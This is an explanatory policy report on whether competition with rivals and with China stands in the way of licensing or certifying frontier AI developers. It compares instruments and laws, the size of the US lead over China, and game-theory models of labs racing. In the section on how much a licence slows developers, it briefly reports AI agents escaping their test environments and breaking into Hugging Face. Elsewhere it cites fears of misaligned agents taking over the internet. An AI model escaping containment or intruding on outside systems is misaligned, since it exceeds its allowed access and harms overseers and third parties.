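# Competitive pressure as a barrier to mandatory licensing or certification of AI developers

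## What licensing, certification and professional standards would require of AI developers

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who write about AI policy call them frontier developers. Since 2023 legislators have debated whether these companies should need a government's permission, or an outside body's certificate, before they train or release a model. Both sides cite competition. Opponents argue that a company that has to wait for permission will fall behind one that does not. Supporters argue that a company in a race cannot be careful alone without falling behind, so it needs a rule that binds its rivals as well. The strength of each argument depends on what the rule would require, and the proposals differ a lot on that.

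### Four questions

It helps to ask of any proposed rule whom it binds, at what moment, who decides, and what happens when the decision goes against the developer. The usual answers are these:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When | Who decides | After a refusal or failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | A company, sometimes separately for each model | Before training, internal use or release | A public authority | The activity is illegal; the authority can also withdraw a licence later |
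| Certification | A company, product or person | Usually before sale or release | A qualified body, public or private | No certificate, which blocks the activity only if a law demands one |
| Registration | A company | Before it operates | Nobody, beyond a check that the form is complete | A fine for operating unregistered |
| Disclosure duty | A company | At release, after an incident, or on a schedule | The company, which writes the document | A fine for a missing or false document |
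| Third-party audit | A company | Periodically | An outside auditor | An adverse report, sometimes with a penalty |
| Professional standards | An individual practitioner | Throughout a career | A professional body or the state | Loss of the right to practise |

A licence in the strict sense requires a developer to get permission from an authority that can refuse or withdraw it. A company without a certificate, by contrast, may not be breaking any law. If a statute forbids release without a certificate, though, certification works much like a licence issued by a body other than the authority, and much depends on who that body is. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow only government-approved firms to issue certificates.

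The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, combines several of these instruments. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, large developers would need a certificate that they comply with a framework they choose. An independent verification organisation would judge whether very large developers' safety practices are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer might have to stop work that had never required permission.

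Requiring a licence to train a model, rather than only to release it, would also delay a developer's research on its next model. A developer that needs a licence only for release can still use the finished model internally, including for that research.

### Hard cases

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a federal AI law. Its first pillar was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Summaries of the outline differ on what companies would have had to do. The law firm Akin wrote in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) that they would "register" with the body. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the plan, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that a company developing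 a model like GPT-4 would have to apply for and receive a licence.

Those are very different burdens. The senators probably meant a licence that the oversight body could refuse. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, from another law firm, explains that the body could audit companies seeking a licence, and there is little point in auditing applicants it cannot turn down. Congress never enacted the outline, which is listed in an archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

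California's SB 53 requires no permission at any stage. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, which explains how it decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic and what it does about them, and then follow it;
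- publish a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, before or at the moment of release;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model meets them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

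New York's law includes a registration requirement that looks more like a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and this section of the act contains no safety test that a developer could fail. The act otherwise follows California's law closely, but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

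Illinois has a similar filing duty and adds an annual outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the main difference from the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own published framework, but does not judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot stop a release. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer and requires the lead auditor to sign the findings. It also requires the audit firm to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. This experience requirement is about as close as any of the three laws comes to a professional standard, but it applies only to auditors, and the engineers who train the models need no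 qualification.

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment, which is closer to compulsory certification, but it applies to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before a provider puts such a system on the EU market, it must show that the system meets requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider makes this assessment itself and signs a declaration. For some systems, including AI in many medical devices, an outside "notified body" must issue a certificate before the provider may sell the system, which makes the certificate close to a licence.

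General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. Instead, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and keep it secure. These duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can also apply them to smaller models it designates.

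### Regulating models or regulating companies

Any such rule needs a criterion for when it applies, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computing power used in training. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead cover companies, for example those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power.

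Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that performs better the longer it spends processing a user's question. Training compute does not capture that gain. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a failed run that the company restarts from a checkpoint. If a covered model helps discover a more efficient design, the next model might fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to answer these questions differently, and expect some companies to keep their models just under the threshold.

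The choice of trigger also affects how much a rule would slow a company down, though Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. A company that releases six models a year has to apply six times if each model needs a licence, but only once, followed by supervision, if the company itself is licensed. A company licence would therefore probably delay developers less in a race but be a weaker check on any particular model.

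Company triggers miss small firms, however. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 targeted. He was objecting to a threshold based on compute and cost, but the objection applies equally to one based on revenue or spending. Exempting small firms also affects competition, because large companies would face a rival that the rule does not bind. SB 53 uses both kinds of trigger, compute for the model and revenue for the company, and the legislature conceded in the bill's findings that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

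### What is in force in December 2026

No US statute requires a general licence to train or release an AI model. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models also apply. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, including conformity assessment, to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's filing duty starts the same day, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November 2026, stronger testing and security duties were still only proposals (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the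 Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of unreleased models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. But the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), both call the result licensing in practice.

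### What each instrument costs in a race

Delay is the most obvious burden, and it comes almost entirely from licensing and compulsory certification. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if it alone had to wait 30 days for a decision. If both had to wait, the lead would stay the same. SB 53 adds no waiting period, because a company may publish its report on the day of release. The company may still need time for the tests promised in its own framework, but it decides how much testing to promise.

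Uncertainty can be worse than delay, because a company can plan around a fixed 30-day wait but not around a review with no deadline or a standard nobody can state in advance. Standards for AI are hard to state in advance because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties in a model, or even which properties should cause concern. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute makes a related objection to approval modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's process, on the ground that AI models are not drugs.

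The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-approval in general, also warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. Even supporters of pre-approval can accept that a broad power to refuse makes such abuse more likely. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Vague wording can also make a duty less burdensome for the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 to the EU, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

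The state laws limit what competitors can learn from a developer's disclosures. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois auditors see unredacted material, but the engrossed bill lets the developer restrict their note-taking and require them to read it on its premises. Rivals learn little from a report published on release day that they could not soon learn by using the model, but a leaked application for permission to train a model would reveal a company's plans months earlier.

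Even so, legislators in two states have dropped requirements for outside evaluation. CSIS reports that early versions of New York's bill required third-party evaluation, and that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. This suggests that developers see outside evaluation as a burden, though the reason could be expense or a shortage of qualified evaluators as much as fear of losing ground to rivals.

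The penalties for breaking these laws are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". In the engrossed Illinois bill, the penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Either sum would matter little to a company that thought a few weeks' lead was worth billions, but a licensing authority could take away that lead.

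## The argument that licensing would make a company or country lose the AI race

Opponents of licensing usually make the competitive case against it in a sentence or two. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat the best American ones on several tests. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, responded by criticising a push for US agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

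1. AI developers are in a race, and whoever leads it gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. A licence slows down the developers that must hold one.
3. Some important competitors will not need the licence.
4. Falling behind those competitors would do more harm than the licence would prevent.

The conclusion that the government should not require the licence follows only if all four premises are true. For example, if the leader gains no lasting advantage, a delay means losing some revenue and little else.

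People make the argument about companies and about countries, often in the same breath. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. (They did not conclude that nobody should slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing everyone.)

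The company version is weaker as an argument about public policy. A federal licence would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so premise 3 is mostly false of the race among them. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because Google overtaking OpenAI would be bad for OpenAI but not obviously for anyone else. A company can reply that it is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it, but every company can say that. In the national version, the competitor is China, which an American licence would not bind, and the whole country would bear the loss. A company that dislikes a rule therefore has good reason to argue from competition with China rather than with other American companies.

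OpenAI and Google both cited the AI race in arguing against state AI laws in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on a planned AI strategy. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that China benefits when American states pass their own AI laws, since these are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google (2025) called the American lead "not assured" in its *Response* and asked the government to override state laws on frontier models.

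Both companies objected to a patchwork of state laws. A single federal licence would address that complaint, but not the one about China.

### How long a lead lasts

Giving up safety checks to protect a lead of a few months is worthwhile only if the lead will grow. The usual reason to expect this is that better AI builds better AI. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for The Washington Post, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril, who contrasts AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more, but a country with weaker AI might never catch up because its rival's models would keep improving faster.

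Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

The most detailed attack on the argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article by Abiri (2025), who teaches at Peking University. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri does not dispute that there is a race, but asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, and finds that they rely on three assumptions close to premises 1, 2 and 4: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

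Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On this view, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. The same evidence also makes falling behind less frightening, since a country could presumably catch up just as quickly.

Abiri's figures do not refute Brose, because they come from a period before models had started improving themselves in earnest, and Brose was talking about models that do. The leaders' advantage since the summer of 2026 is more telling, and it has not grown among models that the public can use. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights, and its successor was 64 days behind in November, according to measurements described below. The leading companies may be further ahead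 with models they have not released, and self-improvement would probably appear in those models first.

Theft could also end a lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take much of it overnight. China could do so by stealing a model's weights, copying research secrets, or training its own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Parrack adds that the leading American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. If that is right, a licence that required better security might protect the lead despite the time needed to obtain it.

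It is also unclear what a country would be leading in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notes that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A military lead depends on whether one side can do something the other cannot defend against, such as a cyberattack on weapons systems, and a lead of a few points on a general benchmark is weak evidence of that.

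### How much a licence slows developers

China's rules are the closest thing to a test of premise 2. Since 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI models with the government and test them extensively before releasing them to the public. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the rules are mainly about censorship. Testers ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social subjects, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies have to screen their training data in a similar way. They then had to wait for regulators to approve the model, which made the process close to a licence for release.

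The rule did slow Chinese companies down. Some waited several months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Yet China's best models, which were far behind the American ones when the rule took effect, largely caught up over the next few years. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does not credit the rules for this. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation, and adds that enforcement became more streamlined as officials gained experience with the technology.

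The Chinese case shows that a country can require approval before release and still gain ground. It is much weaker evidence that approval doesn't slow companies down, because nobody knows how fast the Chinese companies would have moved without it. They were also followers, who could copy methods that American companies had already shown to work. The same delay might hurt a leader more, because a leader has nobody to copy.

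Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, since companies can plan around clear requirements but not around uncertain liability. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules. One review cited in the article found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding is reassuring about a carmaker's costs over a decade, but much less so about an AI developer that has a three-month lead and must wait a month for approval.

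A developer can also lose time by skipping checks. Parrack reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Over the summer, its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A review that caught such problems early might make up for part of the delay it caused. However, Parrack is writing about a slower pace of research, not licensing, and it is hard to know whether a licensing authority would have caught these problems.

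Premise 2 barely applies to the laws that American states have passed, since none of them makes a company wait for approval. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the most discussed bills of 2025 focused on a few topics such as disclosure.

### Whether competitors escape the rule

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Sacks judged about as capable as a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. He put the American lead at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He also saw R1 as proof that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. He wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", adding "Obviously not", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending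 of Biden-era executive order*.

Sacks was about right on the size of the lead but wrong about China's rules. Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time that China had recently adopted its own rules. The binding pre-release tests that Sheehan describes were by then more than a year old. Sheehan considers these tests far more burdensome than anything in Trump's June 2026 order.

Premise 3 is still true in a narrow sense. An American authority cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model, and once the weights are public, companies and governments anywhere may be able to download and run it. Chinese censorship tests also do not make a model safe in the ways that an American licence would presumably require. But any rule that delays a rival affects the race, whatever the rule's purpose. If Chinese developers already face a delay, an American licence that took about as long would remove the advantage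 American developers now have from not waiting, but would not put them at a disadvantage.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow down if it leaves China permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Premise 3 is therefore likely to stay true for some time, at least for rules aimed at the most dangerous capabilities.

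### Whether falling behind is worse than the harm

Many supporters of the argument treat the fourth premise as obvious. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", and Thiessen ranks it above the other dangers. Amodei gives two reasons in a passage that Bauschard quotes, where he writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

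Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument. When Amodei writes about AI in general, he warns that it could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could reasonably reply that both outcomes are possible and that he fears both, but then winning the race protects a country only if it can control what it has built. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage.

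Abiri objects that deregulation worsens the dangers that national security is supposed to address. In the near term these are cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term countries might deploy systems they cannot control. A country that wins the race is still exposed to all of these, partly from its own companies' models. The argument is persuasive about dangers that cross borders, but it assumes that regulation would reduce them, and a badly designed licence might slow developers while preventing very little harm.

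Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants to slow AI development but accepts that falling behind China would be very dangerous. According to Bauschard, he therefore holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

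The argument depends on how long licensing would delay American developers and how large their lead over China is. Someone can accept that there is a race, that China will not follow American rules and that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, and still support licensing if the delay is shorter than the American lead. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

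### The size of the American lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

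The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops. An estimate of "three months" therefore depends partly on the day it is made.

Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had also been selling access to the model since October 23, the day he wrote. Counting from then, the lag was only 52 days. Willison reported that on another index from the same testing firm, the new model scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the model rated equal to it on Raschka's index. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a somewhat longer lag.

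All of these figures compare publicly available models. Companies on either side may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes of labs in general. Among public models, the lead in late 2026 seems to be roughly two to four months.

The lead was similar in early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, which fits Sacks's estimate of three to six months. Between the two measurements, the United States rescinded Biden's order and required no licences, and the lead did not grow. Deregulation may have kept it from shrinking further, but other factors seem to matter more. For example, Chinese companies have had less computing power and less money, and Brookings describes how they turned to more efficient model designs to compensate.

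### What a 30-day or 90-day review would cost

The US government has considered both periods. According to Sheehan, Trump was about to sign an order in May 2026 that provided for government testing 90 days before release, but he cancelled it and two weeks later signed a version with 30 days. Testing under the order is voluntary. Suppose instead that it were compulsory and bound only American companies, while Chinese companies kept up their present speed.

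The effect depends on whether the company can keep working during the review. If it can, as when only release requires a licence, every release comes 30 or 90 days later, but the time between releases stays the same. If it has to stop, as it might when training or internal use requires a licence, it loses another 30 or 90 days with every model.

The table shows what would remain of the lead, starting from each of Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

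| Review | Starting 93 days ahead | Starting 64 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days, one-off delay | 63 days ahead | 34 days ahead |
| 30 days, repeated for two models | 33 days ahead | 4 days ahead |
| 30 days, repeated for four models | 27 days behind | 56 days behind |
| 90 days, one-off delay | 3 days ahead | 26 days behind |
| 90 days, repeated for two models | 87 days behind | 116 days behind |

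A 30-day review before release is well within Amodei's limit. A 90-day review uses up all or nearly all of the lead. If every model is delayed, the delays will eventually add up to more than any fixed lead, however short each review is. For a company that would otherwise release six models a year, a 30-day delay for each model would use up a 93-day lead in about a year.

This is a simple calculation, and the actual outcome could be better or worse. A review might take longer than lawmakers intend, as happened in China at first. But companies already test their models before release, and some of that testing could run alongside the government's. Releasing American models later might also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they rely on distilling those models.

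Parrack thinks the United States could make up lost time because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, a company that stopped all research for 30 days would catch up about 33 days after resuming.

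Parrack's estimate seems too optimistic for now. If American companies had been gaining ground that fast, their lead would have grown by many months since early 2025, and it has not. Chinese companies have presumably made up the difference through copying and efficiency. The estimate could still come true later if AI does more of the research and American companies keep their secrets.

There is another reason to think a release review would set the country back less than the table suggests. The table counts the days until the public can use a model, but the national version of the argument is mostly about military power and the speed of research. The government and the company that built the model could both use it during the review. The company would lose one to three months of sales, which is a real cost, but it matters mainly to the company version of the argument.

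### The perceived race and the actual one

A company or government can act on the belief that it is in a race whether or not the belief is true. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of this belief, drawing on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance.

In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever the human mind can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz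 funded a website opposing California's bill SB 1047 on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The claim that China is racing to build AGI may be true even though it is useful to the people who make it, but it fits poorly with the evidence on what the Chinese government wants. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, where China hopes it will help with growth and an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the conclusion stated in the title of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

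This weakens the argument against licensing only in part. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and a company can be overtaken by a rival that has no interest in racing. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as close behind the American models as it would be if Beijing had ordered Moonshot to catch up. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said that they want to build AGI, although their companies spend a fraction of what American companies do. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is sprinting for a decisive, world-dominating AI, and premise 4 relies heavily on that idea.

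The perception of a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is common, Americans who oppose rules because China will not adopt them are making China less likely to adopt them.

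### Governments that have acted on the argument

The clearest case is the cut from 90 days to 30 in Trump's order. When he cancelled the first version, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

The US government has also repeatedly tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Lawfare quotes the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it used the same theme. The moratorium did not become law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state rules, arguing that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). The following month Sacks said he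 worried that 1,200 state laws could make America lose the race.

Complying with fifty sets of requirements does cost more than complying with one, even if each is mild. But this supports uniform rules rather than no rules, and Congress could replace the state laws with a federal licence. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. OpenAI noted in its 2025 submission that preemption would take an act of Congress, and California's SB 53 took effect the month after Trump signed the order.

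In Europe, the worry is falling behind both the United States and China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Two months later, the European Commission published an action plan (cited by Abiri) that stressed competitiveness and aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

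Competition was probably not the only motive for the postponement, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late. The race argument also doesn't explain well which rules were postponed. Those rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, while the duties on the companies supposedly in the race, those that train the most powerful general-purpose models, stayed in force.

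## Why companies that want common safety rules may not act alone

A company can try hard to stay ahead of its rivals and still want a law that slows every company down, including itself. Both make sense in a collective action problem, where each party does better by acting in its own interest, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. Anthropic has used the term for AI safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied it to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

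The public does not always gain when companies solve such a problem. In a price war, every company would be better off if all of them stopped cutting prices, but customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law bars the companies from agreeing to stop. Skipping safety tests is more like polluting a river, because it hurts the public as well as the companies.

### Two labs, two choices

Suppose two AI labs are developing similar models. Each can test its model thoroughly before release, or rush. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting its profits and anything else its leaders care about, such as not causing a disaster.

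| | Lab B tests | Lab B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A tests | 6 for A, 6 for B | 1 for A, 8 for B |
| Lab A rushes | 8 for A, 1 for B | 3 for A, 3 for B |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by rushing. Rushing is better for A by 2 either way, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both labs rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by testing.

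This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs can end up rushing even if neither is reckless or ignorant of the risks. Promises to test don't help, because A still gains 2 by rushing even if it believes B will test.

Now suppose a law requires both labs to have a licence, which they can get only by testing. A lab that rushes faces an expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the expected penalty is 2.5, rushing alone is worth 5.5 instead of 8, and rushing when the other lab also rushes is worth 0.5 instead of 3. Testing is now better in both cases, as it is for any expected penalty above 2. Both labs test, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 6 instead of 3. They would still be better off if applying for the licence reduced each lab's payoff by 1 or 2.

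If the authority catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be above 4. The fines in the American state laws are probably much too small by this standard. Often there is no penalty at all, because most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### A competitor outside the licence

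The licence may not bind every developer. Suppose a third developer, in another country, catches up or takes some of A and B's customers while they are testing. Call the loss to each licensed lab L. Each lab then gets 6 − L with the licence and 3 without it, so both support the licence if L is below 3 and oppose it if L is above 3.

With L = 2, for example, each licensed lab gets 4, which is better than 3. With L = 4, each gets only 2. The licence solves the problem between A and B equally well in both cases, but when L = 4 both labs would prefer to have no licence.

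L includes only losses that the licence causes, so customers the outsider would have taken anyway don't count. Nobody can observe L in advance, so the labs have to act on their estimates of it. Two labs in identical positions can take opposite sides on the same bill because one thinks L is 2 and the other thinks it is 4. A lab that sees a one-in-three chance of losing 12, and otherwise expects to lose nothing, should also oppose the licence, because its expected loss is 4.

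This helps to explain why competition with China matters so much in the debate about licensing. Someone can turn the labs against a licence by persuading them that L is greater than 3, even if they still think testing is useful.

### When assurance is enough

A's choice can change if there is no foreign developer and rushing alone is worth 5 instead of 8. Rushing alone might be worth less because customers leave after an accident, or because being first brings little lasting advantage. If A expects B to test, A now prefers to test as well, since testing together is worth 6 and rushing alone is worth 5. If A expects B to rush, it still prefers to rush, since rushing together is worth 3 and testing alone is worth 1.

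Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The good outcome, in which both labs test, and the bad one, in which both rush, are each stable once both labs expect it. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 6p + 1(1 − p) to A and rushing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so testing is better for A when p is above two-thirds.

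In a stag hunt, each lab needs only enough confidence that the other will test. Inspections or a reliable public record might provide that confidence without any penalty. A licence could also help, mainly by providing the same confidence. In the original game, no amount of confidence is enough, because testing is worse by 2 for every value of p.

The philosopher Jon Elster's strict definition of a collective action problem requires that holding back leave a party worse off whatever the others do, which excludes the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues deliberately use a weaker definition, which requires only that holding back leave a party worse off given what it expects the others to do. Two labs that distrust each other therefore face a collective action problem even if their payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

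It is hard to say which of the two games AI companies are playing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American ones, which is some evidence for this. But a company that expects AI to improve itself will put the payoff from rushing alone much higher than 8.

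### Complying alone and supporting a rule

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the difference between wanting a common rule and acting alone. It begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick. Newsweek reported in 1969 that players still did not wear helmets. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the others didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. Another player said after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling notes that television viewers knew he had not.

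A newspaper column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

In the worked example, a lab that starts testing alone goes from 3 to 1. A lab that gets a rule for everyone goes from 3 to 6. So a lab that rushes while asking for a licence is not necessarily a hypocrite, any more than the bareheaded player was. Its refusal to test alone is also weak evidence that it would fight a rule. (Of course, a lab can also ask for a rule insincerely, if it expects that no legislature will pass one.)

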